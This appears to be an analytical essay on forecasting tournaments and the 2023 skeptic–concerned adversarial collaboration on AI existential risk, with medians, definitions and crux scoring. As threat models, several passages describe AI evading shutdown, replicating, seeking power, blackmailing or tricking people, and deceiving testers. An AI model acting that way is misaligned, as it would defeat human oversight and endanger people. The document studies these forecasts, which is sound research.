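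The medians don't rule out that each group gave some weight to the other's forecasts. If each group had moved a tenth of the way towards the other on the log-odds scale, the superforecasters' median would have risen from 0.38% to 0.47%. Leaving out the ten superforecasters who skipped the follow-up survey changed the median by more than that, lowering it to 0.225%.

People outside the tournament faced a similar choice once FRI had published the results. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%. He was torn between deferring to a well-designed poll and trusting his own reading of the arguments, and settled on 20% to 25%. That moved him between a seventh and a quarter of the way to the AI experts' 3% on the log-odds scale. He joked that both groups had endorsed his stubbornness by refusing to defer to each other. The participant who had forecast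 22% said the results hardly affected him.

### When rational people should agree

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must assign the same probability to an event if they share a prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge. A prior is the set of probabilities a person would assign before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

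Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 1% chance of some disaster, which is odds of 1 to 99. Ana reads a report that is four times as likely to exist if the disaster is coming as if it isn't, so her odds rise to 4 to 99, or 3.9%. Ben reads an unrelated report that is half as likely to exist if the disaster is coming, so he falls to 0.5%. They then tell each other their numbers but don't share the reports. Each knows where the other started, so Ana can work out that Ben's evidence halved his odds, and Ben can work out that Ana's multiplied hers by four. Both combine the two factors and arrive at odds of 2 to 99, or 2%.

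The calculation fails if Ana and Ben have different priors. Suppose Ana's is 3% and Ben's is 0.38%, and both read a report that doubles the odds. Ana's forecast rises to 5.8% and Ben's to 0.76%. They have shared all their evidence and agree on its strength, but Ana's odds are still eight times Ben's.

The two sides in the tournament compared AI with different precedents, so they started from different probabilities. Evidence about the AI systems of 2022 could raise both sides' estimates without narrowing the gap between them.

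Enough shared evidence can overcome different priors. The philosophy paper *Change my view* pairs Aumann's theorem with a 1962 result by Blackwell and Dubins. Under that result, people who keep sharing evidence must eventually agree, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible. If Ana and Ben saw evidence 100,000 times more likely if the disaster is coming than if it isn't, they would reach 99.97% and 99.7% despite their different starting points. Nobody in 2022 had evidence that strong about 2100. The seven participants who answered zero for AI extinction also failed to meet the theorem's condition, if they meant zero literally.

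The same evidence can even make rational people disagree more. According to *Change my view*, this can happen when people hold several related beliefs, because the effect of evidence on one belief then depends on the others. If a company catches its AI system deceiving its testers, for example, a forecaster who trusts such companies may conclude that the tests work and lower their estimate of the risk. Another forecaster, who suspects that testers miss most deception, may conclude that there is a lot more of it and raise their estimate.

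Participants also lacked common knowledge that they were all reasoning carefully. They could read their teammates' forecasts, and in the last stage those of other teams, but a forecaster can learn from someone else's number only if she believes that person used their evidence sensibly. Some numbers plainly did not come from careful thought. One participant remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who predicted that fewer than 100 humans would ever be born in the future.

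### Time and attention

Many participants thought few forecasts moved because people put in too little effort. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, which was barely better than ordinary internet debate. Another lost motivation because everything took longer than he had expected; a single initial forecast on pandemics took him about 90 minutes. Someone else had a better experience and thought most of the best discussions came late in the tournament, after many people had left.

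Dropout may help explain why the experts' median moved so little, since about half of them left and could no longer revise their forecasts. It is a much weaker explanation for the superforecasters, because only 19% of them dropped out. If the experts' arguments had persuaded most of those who stayed, the superforecasters' median would have risen noticeably.

The uneven dropout also left experts outnumbered. McCluskey found that 33 superforecasters, 2 AI experts and 5 other experts answered one optional question, on the most computing power used in an AI experiment. He guessed that the imbalance put mild peer pressure on the AI experts. He also thought superforecasters were probably more persuasive, because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities. Both suggestions fit the fact that the experts lowered their forecasts while the superforecasters did not raise theirs.

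Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, rejected low engagement as the explanation for why few forecasts moved after a 2023 follow-up study. He told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people in the follow-up spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and still hardly converged.

McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. The minimum commitment of three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks is 36 to 48 hours. For reading, forecasting, writing and debate, that allows about three hours for each of the 15 questions that each person had to concentrate on, or less than 50 minutes for each of the 59. McCluskey would have dropped most of the questions and argued about when AGI would become dangerous if its goals did not match people's, and how suddenly it would go from human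 to superhuman ability.

Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that many participants had probably never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, may be too little time for even a clever person to absorb them. Yet McCluskey also said that discussion brought sharply diminishing returns after the first couple of weeks. When his team read what the others had written, it rarely found an important point that it had missed. Most teams therefore seem to have seen the main arguments, but people were not convinced. More of the same discussion would probably have changed little, but a narrower discussion might have changed more.

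### Written debate among strangers

Debate in the anonymous comment threads was slow. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning and had to reconstruct it from his notes. He found most other people's notes hasty and hard to follow, and thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging than a dozen near-strangers. Another participant could not recall ever changing his mind through a slow exchange of written comments, although he often had in conversation. He kept wanting to set up calls so that people could examine one another's assumptions, but admitted that calls would have been hard to organise and would have made the exchanges harder for FRI to study.

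McCluskey had one clear success in arguing about AI, with a sceptical participant who thought it a deep mystery how an AI system could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causation, and the man began to think that the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the man had other doubts of the same kind, which they never got around to discussing. If a sceptic's low forecast rests on ten separate doubts, removing one of them after weeks of correspondence will barely change it.

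The format still allowed large changes of mind. McCluskey first put the risk of extinction by 2100 from causes other than human activity at 0.01%. Then someone pointed out in a short written comment that an alien invasion might count, and the organisers eventually confirmed that it would. He raised his forecast to 2%, twice the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes. He changed it this much because the comment raised a possibility that he had not considered and was willing to take seriously.

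AI experts also moved a long way on one question. During the persuasion phase, their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' view. One or two people may account for much of the fall, because very few AI experts answered some of the optional questions. The fall was also not clearly an improvement, since McCluskey's own median for 2030 was $12 billion and he thought the experts' original forecast was more accurate. He wondered whether "the blind leading the blind" described many of the tournament's updates.

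### Trust between the groups

Another participant thought that experts tended to overestimate risks, that superforecasters tended to underestimate them, and that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The order of the stages could have encouraged team loyalty, because each group discussed the questions among its own members before meeting the other. By then, people had defended their forecasts in writing to colleagues who mostly agreed with them.

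This is hard to reconcile with the complaints about anonymity, because someone who feels no connection to a dozen usernames is unlikely to defend a forecast out of loyalty to them. Participants may have felt loyal to a wider group instead, since a person can take pride in being a superforecaster without knowing the others on the team. Knowing when the superforecasters became more sceptical would help to identify the cause. If it happened before they met the experts, discussion among like-minded people is the more likely cause. If it happened afterwards, the experts' arguments may have made them more sceptical.

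Participants also doubted one another's competence. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, and FRI's experts did include published machine-learning researchers. But a superforecaster on his team would have had little reason to defer to the experts there. Some participants also doubted the superforecasters. One recalled a man in his group who maintained that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Several suspected that FRI had been lax about whom it counted as a superforecaster.

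If those doubts were justified, participants were reasonable to ignore the other side's numbers, and the lack of convergence needs little further explanation. But careless forecasting should also have distorted the answers to questions with a long historical record, and the two groups largely agreed on those. Mistrust explains why participants did not adopt other people's numbers, but they could still have judged the arguments on their merits.

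### Forecasts that nobody can check

In ordinary tournaments, a forecaster who stubbornly holds a wrong view soon scores worse for it. Karger and colleagues had warned before the tournament that debates about the distant future tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh one side's claims against the other's. The bonuses rewarded people for persuading others, but nobody lost money for refusing to change a forecast about 2100. By 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and none of those answers could show who was right about extinction.

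In the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, Karger and colleagues argued that the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners weighing weak evidence about the future. They considered it less puzzling if people have limited time and ability and look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. A forecaster who expects a score next year has a reason to look for weak points in their own view. That reason almost disappears on a question about 2100, and they can go on collecting arguments they like.

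Karger and colleagues offered two findings in support. Strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, as one would expect if they were more careful with forecasts that would soon be checked. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, perhaps because people who mostly look for agreement come to believe it is common.

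A simpler possible explanation for the pattern across dates is that the proponents expected the danger to arrive late. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 5% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100. The first thinks AGI would lead to extinction 30% of the time, and the second thinks 0.5%. Ignoring any delay between AGI and extinction, the first would forecast a 1.5% chance of extinction by 2030 and 24% by 2100, while the second would forecast 0.025% and 0.4%. The first forecaster looks fairly moderate about 2030 and extreme about 2100, but used the same 30% figure for both dates.

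The two sides also had little reason to disagree on many of the near-term AI questions. They gave almost the same forecasts for AI performance in 2030 on three standard tests, including one of mathematics. Someone can expect rapid progress on such tests and still doubt that it will lead to a general intelligence, let alone a lethal one.

The pattern also depends on the scale used, because the gap between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' median extinction forecasts, measured as a ratio, was far larger for 2030 than for 2100. If Karger and colleagues identified strong proponents by their high long-range forecasts, those forecasts would be extreme because of how the group was selected, and the same people's answers to other questions would tend to be closer to the average.

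The overestimates of other people's forecasts also have innocent explanations. Someone who knows little about a group can reasonably use their own opinion as evidence of what its members think. People concerned about AI risk may also spend much of their time with colleagues who share their concern, and the tournament's other participants differed from those colleagues.

Both findings concern people with high forecasts, but the explanation should apply equally to people with low ones. A superforecaster could collect examples of AI hype as selectively as an AI expert collects examples of rapid progress. Some later evidence suggests that the sceptics were stubborn, or at least had settled views. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI called back a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most did not want to change their answers. Between the summer of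 2022 and July 2023, the estimate of AI catastrophe on the forecasting website Metaculus rose from 6% to 15%, though newcomers to the site may have caused part of the rise. But a person who already expected AGI by 2100 and thought it fairly safe could reasonably have found little reason to change their mind in the new chatbots.

The tournament's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its distant questions differed from its near ones in subject and difficulty as well as in how soon anyone could check the answers. An experiment could give all forecasters the same question about 2100 and tell a random half that independent judges would publicly grade their reasoning within a year. If the fear of embarrassment keeps people open to opposing evidence, that half's forecasts should converge more than the others'.

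## The 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) followed its tournament of 169 people and dozens of subjects with a 22-person project on the disagreement over AI. Half the participants were skeptics who thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity this century, and the other half were concerned that it was a serious possibility. FRI called the project an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

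Critics had blamed the 2022 tournament's result on shallow discussion, slow comment threads and experts who could not make the case for concern. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test these explanations.

### How the collaboration worked

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report that FRI published in March 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they chose the two groups. All 11 skeptics had taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and stood out for good reasoning and cooperation. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the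 subject. Several members of this group also had good public records on short-run forecasts.

The project ran from 1 April to 31 May. Before it began, FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's research agency ARIA.

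Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned hostile.

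FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. The skeptics therefore had more exposure to the other side's case and more time to think about it.

### What happened to the forecasts

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, once at the start and again at the end.

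| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The odds implied by that group's median were 333 times those implied by the skeptics' median at the start and 208 times at the end. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly become more worried as a group. The most worried skeptic ended at 2%, close to the least worried concerned participant's 2.4%.

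Six of the concerned experts lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and another changed a number only to correct a typing error. Half of the 22 participants therefore moved towards the other side, mostly by small amounts.

Few of the concerned participants credited the discussion for changes in their forecasts. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and politicians were starting to respond. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one gave no reason, and one had come to think that AI was more likely to take power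 from humans than to wipe them out, which would not be a much better outcome.

FRI had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring but took no part in the debate. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 25% to 20% would have happened without the debate.

### What counted as an existential catastrophe

The definition covered human extinction and also "unrecoverable collapse", which could take either of two forms:

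- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100;
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100.

World output in 2022 was about a hundred times that threshold. Suppose AI destroyed every city and left 50 million people farming by hand, each producing $1,000 worth of goods a year, or $50 billion in total. If they and their descendants never did better, this would be an existential catastrophe under the 2023 definition but not an extinction under the tournament's. If AI instead left 4,000 survivors whose descendants rebuilt civilisation within a few thousand years, this would be an extinction under the tournament's definition but not an existential catastrophe under the 2023 one.

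The 2023 figures cannot be compared with those of 2022 because both the event and the selection of participants differed. The skeptics' 0.12% is lower than the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction in the tournament, even though the new event was broader in most respects. Superforecasters had not necessarily become less worried, because FRI had admitted only skeptics who were below 1%, which lowered the group's median. Similarly, the AI experts' 3% and the concerned group's 20% came from different sets of people, and FRI had chosen the concerned group for being worried.

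Participants also estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The skeptics considered this about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, which fits their emphasis on how hard it is to kill everyone. But the two groups' medians still differed 32-fold, so disagreement about whether the last survivors would die explains only part of the dispute.

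### Whether the two sides understood each other

FRI tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first, suggested by critics, was that the two sides had not engaged with each other. At the end of the project, FRI asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers. The concerned group's summary of the skeptical case closely matched the skeptics' own. Both summaries included the points that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably bring dangerous systems under control. The skeptics could also list most of the concerned group's arguments, including the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and the commercial pressure to be careless.

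The skeptics' account of their opponents' views left out an argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed this omission, which matters more than the others. The skeptics had instead added an argument for caution that the concerned group rarely used, that a very dangerous possibility deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The skeptics may have found it easier to see why someone would prepare for a small risk than why someone would think the risk was large.

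Participants were fairly satisfied with the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not. Some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. FRI never directly asked participants whether they felt understood.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement as the explanation. The evidence seems stronger than moderate for the skeptics, who had read the standard case for worry, questioned specialists and worked for 80 hours, and whose median forecast then rose by 0.02 percentage points. It is weaker for the concerned group. They had no matching reading list and half of them worked for 31 hours or less, so the project tested less thoroughly whether the skeptical case could persuade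 them.

### Expectations for the years to 2030

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things of AI in the next few years. If so, they would agree once they saw what happened. FRI asked them how their forecasts would change if particular events took place by 2030. On one of the best questions, a typical pair of opponents expected that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them. FRI asked about the events one at a time, so several surprises together might have had a larger effect. But the responses suggest that most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after 2030.

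### The next thousand years

The median skeptic gave "powerful AI" a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, close to the median concerned participant's 88%. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, as judged by a panel of American economists.

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. These included human extinction caused by AI, whether deliberately, by accident or because people misused it. They also included the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median probability that at least one of these harms would happen in each period.

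| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the project's most quoted result, a 30% chance of severe harm according to the skeptics and 40% according to the concerned. Adding up the other rows instead brings the two groups even closer, at 39.6% for the skeptics and 39% for the concerned. The skeptics' two totals differ because the rows are medians, which need not sum to 100%.

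The two groups disagreed mainly about when the harm would come. The concerned experts placed nearly all of the danger in the decades around the arrival of powerful AI, and thought humanity would be fairly safe if it reached 2100 unharmed. The skeptics thought harm was more likely in the twenty-second century than in the twenty-first. They expected the annual risk to fall after that to about a fifth of its twenty-second-century level, but this final period was long enough that it still contributed the most to their total.

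80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. "Catastrophe" has a broad meaning here. The skeptics' 7.6% forecast for catastrophe before 2100 is about 60 times their forecast for existential catastrophe, so most of it must come from harms that humanity would survive and could recover from. More than half may come from a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI. The median skeptic gave that a 4% chance by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%.

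The groups disagreed most about whether AI would cause extinction without human misuse. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. For unintentional extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.01%. The forecasts were much closer for extinction caused by people misusing AI, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics found it easier to imagine people doing terrible things with AI than AI doing them on its own.

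Even over a thousand years, the two groups agree less closely than one might think from the 30% and 40% figures. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave a lower chance of avoiding all these harms than the median skeptic did. A forecast for the year 3023 is even harder to check than one for 2100, and many participants on both sides said their long-range forecasts deserved little confidence.

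### When AI would displace humans

FRI asked participants in what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned experts and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

The skeptics therefore expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but to need another 350 years to take their place. Rosenberg and colleagues examined their written reasons and held follow-up calls with three of them. The skeptics had several explanations for the delay:

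- The last 5% of tasks might include some of the most important ones. Self-driving cars had shown how long the final difficulties can take.
- Machines find physical skills such as walking and grasping harder than many tasks that people consider intellectual, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. An AI system that cannot act in the physical world will struggle to gain control of land, mines and factories.
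- Developers might run out of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sight, sound and touch as people do.
- People might build powerful AI and choose not to use it widely, because of its cost or its dangers. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned.

The concerned experts replied that an AI system would not need robots if it could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it. They also expected AI to speed up AI research and so progress quickly from human-level to far superhuman ability. On that view, the last 5% of tasks would soon be automated, since AI systems would be helping to automate them.

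The skeptics' reasons explain a delay of decades more easily than a delay of centuries. Self-driving cars are years late, but it would be strange if robotics remained a serious obstacle in 2300, after two centuries of research by machines better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. FRI lists the gap between the skeptics' two dates as an open question. Many skeptics may not have had a detailed timetable in mind and may have chosen 2450 to mean that it would take a very long time, if it happened at all.

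Some skeptics also expected futures that the question did not fit. They thought AI might remain a tool, like the internet, or gradually merge with humans. Others thought AI might cause civilisation to collapse, followed by a recovery in which the survivors kept AI under control or did not rebuild it.

Forecasts of economic growth showed a similar split. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. The lowest forecast from a concerned participant (15%) was above the highest from a skeptic (11.2%). Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of an existential catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said it would make one more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. Others reasoned that people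 could get that much useful work out of AI only if they had learned to control it.

### Whether AI would want everyone dead

Both groups expected powerful AI, so much of the risk depended on what it would try to do. The skeptics argued that an AI system could have countless goals, and that killing people would help achieve few of them. One asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, including those that never enter a house. Another put the chance that a superintelligent system would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some other skeptics considered that too high. The skeptics also said that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that a system trained on human writing might absorb human values.

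The concerned experts relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. The cockroach comparison has the same weakness as the tournament's raccoon comparison, because a system seeking to acquire land could kill the inhabitants without intending to.

One concerned participant also argued that building a safe system might not be enough, because somebody will eventually give a very capable system a goal with no natural limit. A safe system could protect people only by stopping the dangerous one, and it may be too weak to do that if developers made it safe by restricting what it can do. The same participant doubted that human training data would produce human values. A person can learn to predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal. An AI system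 could likewise learn to predict human behaviour, then act quite differently from a human in a situation its training had not covered.

The skeptics thought instrumental convergence was possible but wanted to see it happen before giving it much weight. The concerned experts thought that waiting for a demonstration could be fatal.

### Different starting points

FRI's last explanation was that the groups disagreed about matters more basic than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a few decades. The concerned group thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would go on living safely beside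 something much more intelligent than they are, because many large mammals had gone extinct on most continents after humans arrived.

One concerned participant said the two groups differed in which outcome they treated as the default. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has four steps, and a forecaster with no idea about any of them gives each a 50% chance, the skeptics' method gives extinction a chance of about 6%. The concerned group's method gives survival that 6% chance, and extinction about 94%. Further discussion of any single step would not settle which list to use.

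In principle, the answer to that question depends on whether a powerful AI system built without special care would usually leave people alone or usually harm them, which returns to the argument about goals. Neither side had such a system to examine, so each relied on the kind of evidence it generally trusted. The skeptics preferred historical frequencies and real demonstrations, and doubted that any long theoretical argument could predict how a complicated world would respond. The concerned participants thought historical frequencies were a poor guide to something so new, and were more willing to follow an argument through several steps.

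The groups also trusted different people. The concerned group said they would lower their forecasts a great deal if leading AI safety researchers became less worried, but most skeptics said this would not affect them. The skeptics paid more attention to what other superforecasters thought.

FRI also noticed possible differences in personality. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned experts were more open to new experiences. But most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who do this kind of work by choice, so their diligence may do little to explain why they doubted AI risk.

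### Objections and replies

Each group had 11 people, so its median is one person's answer, the sixth highest. FRI picked the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts and forecasters are in general. FRI could reply that it wanted to test explanations for a disagreement it had already found, and that a small group let participants engage much more closely than the tournament did.

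The way FRI chose the skeptics is a more serious problem, because it made them less likely to be persuaded. All 11 had already spent part of 2022 in a tournament that rewarded people for changing one another's minds, and FRI then selected from those with forecasts below 1%. This excluded anyone whom the arguments had moved far above that level. The skeptics' resistance in 2023 is good evidence that committed skeptics stay skeptical, but weaker evidence about how an ordinary superforecaster would respond to 80 hours of the same material.

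The question about displacement leaves unclear how to answer if people hand most decisions to AI advisers that serve them faithfully, or if they slowly turn themselves into something partly artificial. Two forecasters who expected the same events could therefore answer "2060" and "never". FRI has acknowledged that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad, and some participants said that displacement need not be a bad outcome. Different readings of the question may explain part of the 405-year gap. They cannot explain the whole dispute, because the groups were also hundreds of times apart on the questions about extinction, which were much clearer.

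Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also argued over the claim that the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments more than the skeptics do. One objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. If they trust such arguments only when the subject is AI, the reader said, it might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. The institute has no data on this, but says it would like to find out whether the difference extends to other debates.

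Another reader thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. Nobody has built AGI, supply chains that run without people, or a technology that could kill every human, so a skeptic can argue from that record alone. Someone who expects a break with the record has to explain what will change and how it will lead to disaster, which takes several steps whatever kind of argument they usually prefer.

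A third reader accepted the explanation but thought it was little comfort to the concerned, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for their length. This reader saw a very strong warning sign in the case's failure to move people with excellent forecasting records even to 1% or 2%. The concerned also had more to lose by changing their minds, since if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. The warning would be stronger if FRI had chosen the superforecasters at random, but it chose them for their low forecasts, and their records came mostly from questions about the next year or two.

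### The journal article and later work

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a 17-page peer-reviewed account of the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its title emphasizes how far people changed their minds. Its subtitle refers to the limits of adversarial collaboration, whereas the 2024 report referred to "potential and pitfalls". Peer review adds an outside check on the analysis, but it cannot make up for the small groups or the lack of a comparison group.

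Limited movement is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had participated in them on whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when each side's theory held, without either side giving up its own. They could learn this by running studies together, but the participants in the 2023 collaboration had no experiment that could show what a superhuman AI system would do.

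FRI has suggested that future collaborations might succeed with smaller groups of people who work especially well together, support from researchers, more time and in-person meetings. Adding only more time looks unpromising, since the skeptics' median moved so little after 80 hours. FRI could learn more by recruiting superforecasters regardless of their views on AI and giving only a random half of them the reading, access to specialists and the calls. If that half's forecasts rose well above the other half's, it would show that the case for worry had persuaded people who weren't selected for their skepticism.

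## The search for near-term questions that would change minds

Participants in the 2023 collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions about the next few years whose answers would change their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. Together with FRI's staff, they came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took each participant about ten minutes to forecast and four that took about an hour. All but one would have an answer by the end of 2030.

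A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change people's minds. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters within three years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. If that happened, the median skeptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3% instead of 0.1%. But the skeptics gave it only a 0.25% chance by 2030, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

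### Scoring a crux for one person

Let C mean that the answer to the crux is yes, and U that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI asked each participant for P(C) and for P(U | C), the probability of catastrophe if the answer is yes. It then calculated the probability if the answer is no, because the two possible future beliefs must average back to the present one:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

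Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to 15.7%, because the weighted average of the two forecasts must equal her current one (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%).

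Anyone who expects to be more worried later, on average, should be more worried now. One skeptic realised during the project that there was perhaps an even chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They decided the forecast was too low and raised it tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%. This principle also limits how much skeptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

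Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two beliefs. For an old probability q and a new probability p, the divergence is

K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much better the new belief would score than the old one under a logarithmic scoring rule, on average, if the new belief is right. VOI is the average divergence over the two answers:

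VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's divergence is 0.00797 if the answer is yes and 0.00266 if it is no. Her VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be the most informative answer possible. For Alice that would be worth 0.217, so the crux gives her 2.1% of the maximum. Percentages make the groups easier to compare, because people who are already nearly certain have little left to learn. The maximum is about 0.24 for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and only 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

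### The strongest cruxes for each group

The table shows four of the highest-ranked cruxes for each group. Each figure is a separate median, so the forecasts in a row won't necessarily average to one person's starting belief.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned** | | | | |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
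| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the problem of aligning AI with human goals | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |
| **Skeptics** | | | | |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
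| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% | 0.04% |

The only top crux the groups shared was what their own peers would think. Most of the concerned group's strongest cruxes were about whether people would learn to make AI safe. The skeptics wanted to see whether anything could kill everyone and whether real AI systems would seek power. Research that answered one group's questions would therefore often do little to persuade the other.

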